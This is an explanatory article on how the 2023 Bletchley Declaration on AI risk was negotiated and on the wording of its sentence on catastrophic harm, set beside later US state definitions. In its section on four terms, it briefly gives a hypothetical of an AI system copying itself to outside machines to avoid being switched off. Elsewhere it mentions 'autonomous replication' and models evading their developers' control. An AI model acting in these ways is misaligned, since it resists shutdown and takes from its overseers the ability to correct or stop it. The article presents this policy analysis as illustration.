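# The wording of the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic AI risk

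## The summit and the document

The Bletchley Declaration is an international statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that 28 states and the European Union agreed on 1 November 2023. The United Kingdom hosted the two-day AI Safety Summit where they agreed it, at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire. In the fourth of the declaration's ten paragraphs, the United States, China, the EU and the other parties accepted that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from "the most significant capabilities" of the most advanced AI models.

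### Why the UK called the summit

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 in the government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A week earlier, dozens of experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. Officials cited that warning, and Sunak added that no country could deal with the problem alone. The government also had a national motive. It ranked the UK third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and argued that leaving the EU allowed it to act faster.

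Sunak gave his fuller reasons in a speech on 26 October, less than a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks and fraud. He added that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the experts' statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He wanted the summit to produce "the first ever international statement about the nature of these risks", because governments could not work together on the risks without a shared understanding of them.

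On 4 September, the UK government had published five objectives for the summit. The first two, which bear directly on the Declaration, were a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action, and a "forward process" for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks. The other three concerned safety measures at companies, joint research, and the good uses of AI. "Frontier AI" meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to *Frontier AI*, the UK government's background paper for the summit.

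The organisers deliberately kept the agenda narrow. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, identifies misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk they chose to focus on. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation mostly to national governments and to international processes already under way.

That choice drew criticism before the summit began. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, described complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that more than 100 civil society organisations had signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". They objected that large technology companies dominated it and that the workers AI would affect were excluded. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for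 effective governance* (2023) predicted that the meeting would produce no new regulatory framework and cited the rivalry between the United States and China as one difficulty.

About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris in place of President Biden. On the day the talks opened, The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that the leaders of Canada, France and Germany were also expected to stay away. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). In his speech, Sunak had defended inviting China, arguing that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

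The governments issued the Declaration on the opening day, so the discussions at Bletchley Park had little chance to shape its wording. Officials had worked out the text beforehand from drafts, one of them dated 16 October. People sometimes credit the Declaration with separate agreements reached on the second day. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants agreed on 2 November to support a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a smaller group of countries agreed with AI companies on a plan for testing new models before release.

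### How a summit declaration works

Governments at a summit normally adopt a joint text by consensus, without a vote. The text passes if no government present objects, which is how Gu (2025), in *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means*, describes the tradition of the G20 group of large economies. Any government can therefore hold up a phrase until the others drop it, soften it, or add a qualifier such as "as appropriate" that weakens a claim or a promise. *Practicalities and principles of consensus*, written for the British Foreign Policy Group by someone who had helped to negotiate a youth statement for the G7, the club of seven rich democracies, describes how negotiators watered down or scrapped any proposal that lacked the support of every member, however well written it was.

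The G20 had softened its language on Russia's invasion of Ukraine two months before Bletchley. In 2022 its leaders had directly condemned Russia's aggression and demanded that Russian troops withdraw from Ukraine. According to meadowlakeNOW's *G20 leaders reach consensus early, softening language on Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2023), their September 2023 declaration did neither and instead called for an end to attacks on infrastructure. Canadian officials said the wording had taken months.

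Refusing to agree gives a government leverage only while the other governments want its name on the text. At the 2025 G20 summit, the South African hosts went ahead despite American opposition, citing what they called "sufficient consensus", which Gu treats as a break with precedent. The Bletchley hosts had built their event around bringing the United States and China into one agreement, so an objection from either would presumably have carried great weight.

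A reader can infer from a phrase in a consensus text that no government present refused it, but not that every government believes it or would have written it itself.

*G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025) distinguishes the communiqué, which all leaders negotiate and accept, from the chair's summary, in which the host may express views that some participants do not share. Bletchley produced both kinds of document. In its summary, the UK recorded two suggestions that do not appear in the Declaration: that developers should prove a model safe before deploying it, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch".

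The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states or international organisations, governed by international law, by which the parties intend to create legal rights and duties. A document titled a declaration can be a treaty, as is the 1984 "Joint Declaration" between Britain and China on Hong Kong. More often, though, governments choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to be legally bound, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The Bletchley Declaration is also not legally binding, and its promises carry only political weight.

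### The ten paragraphs

The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments did not number the paragraphs, but numbers make it easier to find a phrase in the text.

1. The signatories begin with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI and affirm that people should develop and use it in a way that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible".
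2. They observe that AI is already at work in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice, call this "a unique moment to act", and list the public benefits they hope for, from food security to clean energy.
3. They acknowledge "significant risks" in those same areas of daily life and name human rights, fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content among the matters that need attention.
4. They define frontier AI, trace substantial risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", express special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and state the potential for catastrophic harm.
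5. They describe many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and resolve to cooperate on them, while endorsing "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation that each country may fit to its own circumstances.
6. They give companies, civil society and academia a role beside governments, and welcome policies that help developing countries to build up their own AI capacity.
7. They place "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, to be met through testing and evaluations, and encourage openness about plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities.
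8. They set an agenda of two points: a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and risk-based policies in each country, which may differ from one another.
9. They resolve to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".
10. They resolve to keep up a global dialogue and further research, and look forward to meeting again in 2024.

The sentence on catastrophe is the fifth of six in paragraph 4, and the word "catastrophic" appears nowhere else. Paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 6 concern AI in general and do not mention frontier AI. A government that cared mainly about development aid or discrimination could find its concerns addressed there without taking much interest in paragraph 4.

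### Counting the signatories

The list at the end of the Declaration has 29 entries, made up of 28 states and the European Union. The EU appears under the heading "countries represented" because a closing note defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers. The published text lists participants where a treaty would have signatures, but they are usually called "signatories". UK ministers told Parliament that 28 governments had signed (*Update on the AI Safety Summit*, UK Parliament, 2023), and the Australian Government likewise counts 28 countries and the EU as having signed.

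Other figures appeared at the time. The Irish News reported 27 governments on the day the summit opened, based on the previous day's official list of confirmed attendees, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). That list included New Zealand, which then did not take part, and omitted Chile and the UK, the host. Removing New Zealand and adding the other two gives 28. Radio New Zealand's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) wrongly gave 29, apparently because it counted the EU once among the countries and again in addition to them. The UK government's own press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), is inconsistent, because its opening summary includes the EU in the 28 countries while its main text adds the EU to them.

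New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, its technology minister, Collins, said the step complemented a ministerial statement the country had signed in Seoul that May. The Declaration now has the support of 29 states and the EU, although the list of those represented at Bletchley still has its original 29 entries.

### Four terms

Two of the terms that recur in arguments about the Declaration describe how large a harm could be, and two describe how it could happen.

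Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as several million deaths from an engineered virus. The signatories set no threshold for what counts as catastrophic, in deaths, money or anything else.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A virus that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover. Some early coverage blurred this difference. New Zealand's Science Media Centre, in *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023), reported that the signatories had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The declaration refers to catastrophic harm but does not specify harm to humanity as a whole.

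Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance when a criminal gang uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. While preparing the summit, the UK government gave biological attacks, cyber-attacks and interference with critical systems as examples.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot correct or stop it. Suppose a company instructs a system to keep a service running. When engineers try to switch the system off, it copies itself to outside machines, and they cannot find all the copies. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, used a looser description in *What does the future of AI look like?*, where he spoke of advanced systems that act in ways "not aligned with our values and intentions". His wording also covers a system that misbehaves until its operators turn it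 off, which is a design failure but not a loss of control in the strict sense.

Participants at Bletchley Park disagreed about how seriously to take these possibilities. The UK's own summary records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", with some participants pressing the threats that AI already posed to democracy, human rights and equality. The government's background paper acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, told the summit on its first morning that "no one in this room knows for sure" whether the next jumps in computing power would bring new capabilities or harms. Despite their disagreements about AI, the governments accepted one sentence on catastrophe.

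## How the text was negotiated

British officials had less than nine weeks to get the other governments to agree on a single text. They opened formal talks in the week of 4 September 2023, aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, and published the Declaration on 1 November. They had no earlier summit on AI safety to borrow language from, and some of the other governments had hardly begun to form a view of the technology.

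### The negotiators

Two men led the work for Sunak as his "sherpas", the diplomatic term for officials who negotiate a summit text on behalf of a head of government. The UK government's announcement of 10 August, *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, gives their backgrounds. Jonathan Black, a fellow at Oxford, had been Britain's sherpa to the G7 and the G20 and a deputy national security adviser, so he knew how governments negotiate a communiqué. Matt Clifford, who knew the AI industry, ran Entrepreneur First, a company that backs people who want to found technology start-ups, and chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Very few people from the private sector had ever been sherpas.

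In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview given after the summit, Clifford said he had arrived with a narrow idea of what Britain wanted in AI and what it could offer in return. He then found that companies and countries weighed AI against all their other dealings with the UK. The big technology firms, for example, were at odds with the government over its online safety bill during the same weeks. A government may therefore have conceded a phrase, or insisted on one, for reasons unrelated to AI, and comparing drafts would not reveal those reasons.

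Permanent officials worked alongside the two sherpas. One of them, Emran Mian of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, appeared with Clifford before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, a week after the summit opened. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), is the most useful first-hand account of the preparations. According to Mian, the civil servants and ministers who prepared the summit were also handling Britain's part in the G7's talks on AI, so they were working on two international texts at once.

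### From the first talks to publication

On 4 September the UK government said that Black and Clifford were starting discussions with countries and some frontier AI companies. Of the five objectives it published that day, the first two, on risk and on cooperation, became the core of the Declaration. In its account of the summit, the government credited the Declaration with "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI" and its risks. The UK had therefore fixed the subject of the text before formal talks began. Other governments could argue about the wording and what else to include, but only within a British outline.

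Britain negotiated most closely with the United States. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that his team had been in touch with the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly and then daily. The team also spent "a lot of time" with the European Commission, and Clifford worked extensively with the Chinese government. Almost nothing is public about the talks with the other 25 parties with which Britain had to agree a text, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

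By mid-October the British had circulated a draft communiqué to those attending. Bloomberg reporters Milligan and Deutsch (2023) saw a copy dated 16 October and published excerpts three days later in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. A separate document gave 25 October as the target for final wording. A person familiar with the talks told the reporters that the text could still change but that Sunak's government was close to a final version.

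The excerpts support that person's account. They already pair misuse with problems of control, and they include the special responsibility of developers and the sentence on catastrophe. Between 16 October and publication, the negotiators mostly reworded these ideas, though they removed one idea entirely by cutting a clause about AI systems that seek influence.

On 17 October, the day after the date on the draft, the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. The Department of Commerce was also one of the two American bodies in regular contact with Clifford's team. China did not withdraw from the summit in protest. It is unknown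 whether the dispute affected the text.

It is also unclear whether the negotiators met their deadline. In his speech of 26 October, a day after it, Sunak still said he wanted the summit to produce an international statement on risk. The talks may have overrun, or he may have held back the result until the opening day.

### Beijing

Britain had to defend its invitation to China at home and abroad. The British Foreign Policy Group mentions reports of pushback from other nations and disquiet among parliamentarians, and Sunak's predecessor Liz Truss publicly criticised him for the invitation. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government had decided early on to invite China, for much the same reason Sunak gave in his speech.

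Clifford travelled to Beijing with other members of the summit team before the event, though he did not give a date or say whether Black went with him. The team met officials, companies and academics, and Clifford said it felt like "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, his hosts presented their thinking on risk and governance. They talked about "autonomous replication", meaning an AI system that copies itself without human help, and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford was struck that they sorted the risks much as Western writers on AI safety did in online forums.

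His story helps explain how China could accept a text built on misuse and loss of control, since its specialists were already using both categories. It is weaker evidence of the Chinese state's views, because researchers presenting to a foreign delegation have good reason to use terms the visitors know, and a research institute does not instruct a country's negotiators. In another sign of Chinese interest, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a paper on 26 October calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told Henshall he would not be surprised if officials had approved the paper in advance. He also suggested that Beijing might have joined discussions of safety partly to gain time for its own AI industry.

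### The thin layer and the thick one

In the clearest account of the British strategy, Clifford told ChinaTalk that Bletchley had two layers. The organisers wanted one to be truly global, and had said from the first day that they expected it to be thin. The Declaration belongs to this layer. The other layer joined Western countries, and he called it "quite thick and getting thicker".

The summit's timetable followed the same division. The first day was open to every delegation. On the second, Sunak chaired a security session for like-minded countries only, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, including China. The plan to test new models before release came out of Sunak's session.

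Aaron Bell, a member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether China had objected to the testing plan. Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never meant to include China in that part. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve customers in each other's markets, so the two sides had no common set of companies to test. He added that such intrusive testing required shared values and a long record of cooperation on security.

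This arrangement probably did as much as any single negotiation to make the Declaration vague. The British could accept a global text without the measures that required trust because they had somewhere else to put them. While discussing their differences with China, Clifford told the committee that they "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". When a committee member pressed him on the testing plan, however, he agreed that it was not binding either and that the parties could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

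The two layers confused even people who were there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank whose staff had advised the British on parts of the summit. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed a commitment on testing before release. None of the four is on Clifford's list of the countries in that agreement, which consists of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Clifford is the better witness because he had helped to organise the session.

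Clifford told ChinaTalk that the Bletchley summit fell in "potentially quite a narrow moment" when China felt far behind in AI. American export controls seemed to be working, and people wondered whether the Chinese industry could find a way forward. He reasoned that a country that believed it was ahead would have asked why it should take part. Within months, better chips from Huawei had helped restore Chinese confidence, and he doubted whether the British could have got even as much as they did from a summit in May. He liked the idea that they had "captured something in writing from that window of time".

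Clifford, who negotiated with the Chinese government, was guessing at its motives when he suggested that its signature depended on a passing mood. His guess fits the timing rather well, since China signed two weeks after the United States tightened the chip controls, when a government confident of its position might have stayed away. Drexel, too, thought Beijing might cooperate more on safety if its leaders came to believe that the controls had put American AI out of reach. But Clifford's other remarks suggest simpler reasons. If the door was open from the beginning and Chinese experts already shared the Western list of risks, China may have signed because doing so committed it to little and gave it a place among the leading AI powers. The two explanations are compatible, and Clifford himself wondered aloud whether he was being too pessimistic.

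He was also judging his own work. He told the committee that the results were "probably at the upper end of what we hoped for in the summer", and a story about a closing window makes the British timing look shrewd. His concessions deserve more weight than his praise because they went against his own interest. When his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that Bletchley had been an easy case because governments seldom mind agreeing that a new technology matters, he answered, "I think that's fair", and in the same reply called the global layer thin.

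### What the parties are on record as wanting

Among the parties, the aims of Britain and the European Commission are the best documented. British officials have talked about theirs, and the Commission's appear in the papers that Bloomberg saw.

| Party | Aim on record | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A joint position that AI could do "catastrophic harm", with special concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology; follow-up meetings every six months; an international panel of experts | Documents and sources in Milligan and Deutsch |
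| European Commission | A process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety; an approach in line with the EU's own AI law | Documents in Milligan and Deutsch |
| China | Places at the summit for its academics and companies; every nation's right to develop and use AI; open release of models | Clifford in ChinaTalk; Wu Zhaohui's speech, in Henshall |
| United States | Close collaboration with the UK on safety; no specific request about the text | Clifford's evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |

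The Commission's first aim, a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, was also the second of the objectives that the British had published on 4 September, in almost the same words. When the signatories resolved to keep up a dialogue and to meet again, they gave both the Commission and the British hosts what they had asked for, so neither the Commission's list of aims nor the declaration's text shows which of them pressed harder.

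Its second aim concerned EU law. Milligan and Deutsch report that the Commission wanted the agreed approach to match its legislation, including a focus on misuse in cyber-attacks and on advanced systems' potential to "lose control". EU lawmakers were then in the last stage of negotiating the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into classes by risk, and had not settled whether or how to regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. A summit text that contradicted the Act would have complicated their work. In the text published by the UK government, the signatories allow for "classifications and categorisations of risk" in each country, where appropriate. That phrase was compatible with the EU's Act, with China's existing binding rules, and with Britain's lack of plans for a new AI law.

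Britain also wanted to show off its Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that was learning to test advanced models and became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the team had aimed to have early findings ready, and its work opened each of the roundtable discussions. The Declaration does not name the taskforce, and the closest wording in the October excerpts is a call for "developing relevant public sector capability", which was the taskforce's purpose. A British drafter might well have included the phrase with the taskforce in mind, though any government hoping to build a similar body would have welcomed it.

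The evidence suggests there was a dispute over open models, which their developers let anyone download and adapt, but it does not show who took which side. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked Clifford where agreement had been hardest to reach, in the communiqué or at the roundtables. Clifford declined to discuss the negotiations and offered three themes instead. He named open models first and said that the subject "came up in the communiqué and the roundtables". The other two were how far "safety" should extend to harms such as bias and unequal economic effects, and what would become of countries that used AI but did not make it. He did not say whether governments had argued over either of these when negotiating the text.

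The Declaration takes no position on open release, as one would expect of a consensus text on a subject that divided the participants. Cuéllar recalls that most of the AI safety community there worried about completely open models, while "a few puritans" defended them. Wu, the Chinese vice-minister, spoke in favour of open release on the first day. None of the negotiators has publicly attributed a demand about the text to France. It is an obvious candidate for the same side, because the French company Mistral had built its business around open models and Clifford called Mistral "an important voice to have at the table" among the developers on the second day, but a company's commercial interest is weak evidence of what its government asked for.

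Attending the summit seems to have been a large part of China's aim. Clifford told ChinaTalk that China was very keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent among those who did. Wu said his country was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post. He also said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls. The Declaration does not proclaim that right. The text was already settled when Wu spoke, so his speech indicates what China wanted the world to hear that day. Its negotiators may have asked for the same things in October, or may have saved them for the speech.

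### What the October draft can prove

Almost everything publicly known about how the wording changed comes from one news story, by Milligan and Deutsch. It quotes fewer than 200 words of the draft and its accompanying papers, in four complete sentences and a few fragments, all chosen for their news value. A phrase that appears in the Declaration but not in these excerpts may already have been in the draft, so its absence from them doesn't show that it was added late. The excerpts also don't show the order of the draft's paragraphs or how many versions came before it.

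Two quoted passages that matter later, on the responsibility of developers and on openness about dangerous capabilities, very probably come from the draft, since both closely resemble sentences in the Declaration. The article does not strictly establish this, because the reporters introduce the list containing them as coming from "the draft and other documents".

Where a sentence from the October draft survives, comparing it with the published version shows which words changed, but it is much harder to find out who changed them. The British drafted the declaration and could revise it without being asked, for example after a comment from a lawyer or scientist, or after the leak showed them how a phrase looked in a headline. A government that benefits from a change may have requested it, but the same change usually suits several other governments too.

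Credit is hard to assign even where people have spoken openly. Britain proposed the panel of experts in papers circulated with the October draft. Cuéllar writes that Carnegie's staff were leading advocates of such a panel. Clifford recalled that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had called for something similar, modelled on the UN's climate science panel. All three accounts may well be true, but they concern a proposal that its backers were glad to claim, and governments are less open about words they asked others to remove.

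Comparing the draft with the Declaration shows which words changed, but who changed them can only be inferred unless a source names them. No known public record identifies who requested any change made after 16 October. For example, "significant" in the draft's sentence on catastrophe became "serious" in the Declaration. No government has publicly said it asked for that change, and the request may not have come from a government.

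## The sentence on catastrophic harm, word by word

The signatories state in paragraph 4 that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional ..." The October draft that Milligan and Deutsch excerpted had "significant" where the final text has "serious", and "dangerous" where the final text has "significant". The other 20 words are the same. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, also printed the draft sentence at the time, but it credited Bloomberg with the leak, so its report does not independently confirm the wording.

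### "There is potential for"

The opening words describe a possibility without giving its probability. A government could accept them whether it put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten or one in a million.

The Bletchley sentence describes the severity of the harm but not its likelihood. Officials can write about rare disasters more precisely. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that drafts rules for states, covered both in its articles on harm that crosses borders. *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) describes the danger of an "ultra hazardous" activity as one that people rarely expect to materialise but that could reach "grave" proportions if it did.

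The opening of the sentence states as a present fact that the potential for catastrophic harm exists. It has no "may", although earlier in the same paragraph the signatories write that substantial risks "may arise". It also has no verb that reports an attitude, such as "note", "recognise" or "are especially concerned", which they use elsewhere in the Declaration. "These AI models" are those that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, so the governments did not say that the chatbots of 2023 could cause a catastrophe. A government could sign believing that only later, stronger models had the potential.

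### "Serious, even catastrophic"

The word "even" ranks "catastrophic" above "serious". If the negotiators had written "serious or catastrophic harm", the two adjectives would have carried equal weight. Without "even catastrophic", the sentence is still a complete statement about serious harm, which hardly any government would dispute. This gave a hesitant government a moderate claim to point to at home, while the British kept the strong word they had wanted from the start.

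Between October and publication, the milder adjective changed from "significant" to "serious". In ordinary English this is a small step up, since a significant effect may be merely large enough to notice, while "serious" implies cause for worry. The Commission's articles offer some support for this reading, because their threshold is a risk of "significant" harm across a border. But the Commission also lists "significant, serious or substantial" together as degrees below "grave", so the difference between "significant" and "serious" cannot be great.

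The drafters may have made the change to avoid repetition rather than to alter the strength of the warning. Once they had decided to write "the most significant capabilities" at the end of the sentence, keeping the earlier wording would have meant using "significant" twice in 22 words.

Neither the British nor the Chinese government appears to have published an official Chinese version of the Declaration. Such a version would help show how strong a word Chinese officials believed they were accepting, since Chinese, like English, has several words for disasters of different sizes.

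### "Harm"

The Bletchley Declaration does not specify who would suffer the "harm", how large it would be or over what period it would occur. The word could refer to deaths, financial losses or damage to a country's institutions.

News reports quickly specified who might be harmed, which the Declaration's sentence does not. Stacey and Milmo (2023) wrote of a risk "to humanity" in the Guardian article *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk*, as did New Zealand's Science Media Centre. RBC-Ukraine's *'Catastrophic danger'*, which cited the Guardian, presented the words of its headline as a quotation from the Declaration, but they do not appear there.

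The sentence also sets no time period for the harm, so it is unclear whether harm that builds up slowly counts as catastrophic. For example, criminals might use AI to run thousands of small frauds a day, which together cost a country several billion dollars over ten years. No single fraud would be serious for anyone but its victim. The total might be catastrophic, or it might be a chronic nuisance of the kind that governments already live with.

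### "Either deliberate or unintentional"

The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" was in the October draft, and the negotiators did not change it. It covers two kinds of harm without ranking them. Deliberate harm would include a terrorist group's use of a model to design a pathogen. Unintentional harm would include a blackout caused when an AI system running part of a power grid misreads its data. Unintentional harm also includes loss of control, along with ordinary faults and human error.

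The word "or" helped governments with different worries to sign. A claim joined by "or" is true if either half is true, so a government that feared only criminals and terrorists and one that feared mainly faulty systems could both accept the sentence without endorsing each other's fear. Read strictly, the sentence says only that at least one of the two kinds of harm is possible. Most readers will take it to mean that both are, and the Declaration does mention both misuse and problems of control earlier in the paragraph.

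California's legislators later chose the firmer wording. In one of the findings that open their 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, they express concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The word "both" meant that a legislator who voted for the bill accepted each cause. New York's legislators used nearly the same finding in a 2026 bill, but in the text published by the New York State Senate it ends at "catastrophic risks" and mentions no causes.

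The sentence covers both deliberate and unintentional harm, which fits the little that is known of the parties' concerns. The European Commission had asked for attention to both. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, on the speech by Wu, the Chinese vice-minister, took human control as its theme. That suggests unintentional harm mattered to Beijing, although a headline is weak evidence of what Wu's colleagues had asked for in the negotiations.

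The sentence gives equal weight to deliberate and unintentional harm, but the two call for different precautions. A developer can guard against misuse by checking who its customers are and blocking requests for help with weapons. It has to guard against accidents by testing how a system behaves in realistic conditions and making sure that operators can step in. A government with money for only one of these programmes can't use the sentence to decide between them.

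"Deliberate" also doesn't specify whose intention counts, so its plain meaning includes harm that a state inflicts on purpose, for instance through its armed forces or intelligence services. California's legislators excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. The Declaration contains no such exception, though few of the governments that signed it are likely to have thought the word applied to their own actions.

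### "The most significant capabilities" and the removal of "dangerous"

A capability can be significant because it is useful. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, can help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them. "Dangerous", the word in the October draft, covers only the harmful use. Belga News Agency's *US, China and EU sign statement on risks of artificial intelligence* misquotes the final sentence, attributing the harm to the models' "key capabilities", probably because someone had translated it out of English and back again. The mistake shows how neutral "significant" is, since a translator could easily turn "most significant" into "key" but would hardly do the same with "most dangerous".

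In one respect, however, the published wording is a stronger claim than the draft's. The draft's claim that dangerous capabilities can do harm is close to true by definition. The signatories accepted that harm could come from the "most significant" capabilities, which may well be the ones people want the models for. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this or simply wanted a softer word.

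They removed "dangerous" from three other passages as well.

| Subject | Excerpts from October | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Source of catastrophic harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI systems | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Developers' responsibility | "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" | AI systems that are "potentially harmful" |
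| Openness about plans | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

"Dangerous" occurs four times in the draft excerpts and nowhere in the Declaration. The full draft may have contained it more often. Four replacements out of four are unlikely to be a coincidence, so somebody probably decided to remove the word from the whole text.

The changes in the last three rows lose little meaning. "Dangerous" already means able to do harm, so "potentially dangerous" expressed the doubt twice, while "potentially harmful" expresses it once. "Capabilities that cause harm" is, if anything, blunter than "dangerous capabilities". The drafters chose a word with no negative meaning only in the sentence on catastrophe. They may have done so for style, since "harm stemming from the most harmful capabilities" would have been clumsy.

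The two words still have different associations. "Dangerous" labels a thing, as in dangerous drugs or dangerous goods, and governments tend to license, restrict or ban things with that label. "Harmful" draws attention to effects, which may depend on who uses a system and how. Governments that wanted to attract AI companies, including the British hosts and many of their guests, would have had reason to prefer "harmful".

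Readers soon restored the idea of danger. The Ukrainian headline did so, and *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, summarised the text as addressing "the dangers" of frontier models. The deletion matters more to a lawyer or later negotiator looking for a phrase to reuse than it did to the public.

The negotiators softened the sentence's description of the models by dropping "dangerous", but they did not weaken its description of the harm. They kept "catastrophic", although one determined objection could have removed it, and they kept both causes of harm. "Serious" is at least as strong as the word it replaced.

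### What a definition would have added

To define "catastrophic", the negotiators would have had to set a minimum amount of harm and probably also specify which kinds of event count. Legislators in two American states have since done both.

In California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly gives the same figures. The amount of harm is not enough by itself. The model must also have done one of the following:

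- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York has had two definitions. Its first Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists as enacted in December 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the human toll at 100 or more people. In 2026 the legislature repealed that text and adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now use the same definition. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's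 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, first RAISE Act | New York, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Dead or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must come from a single incident | Yes | No | Yes |
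| Fall in share prices counts | No | Not addressed | No |

These figures are partly arbitrary. Analysts for the California State Assembly recorded a threshold of more than 100 people in an earlier version of SB 53, and nothing about catastrophes makes 50 the correct number. The earlier version also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and required "a dangerous capability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislators later dropped the word "dangerous" from their key sentence, as the Bletchley negotiators did, but replaced it with a list of specific acts.

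The thresholds are also low. A chemical release that seriously injured 60 people could meet California's definition, although few people would compare it to a pandemic. Readers therefore cannot infer from the state laws what 28 governments meant by "catastrophic" in 2023. Some of those governments may have had in mind a disaster thousands of times larger.

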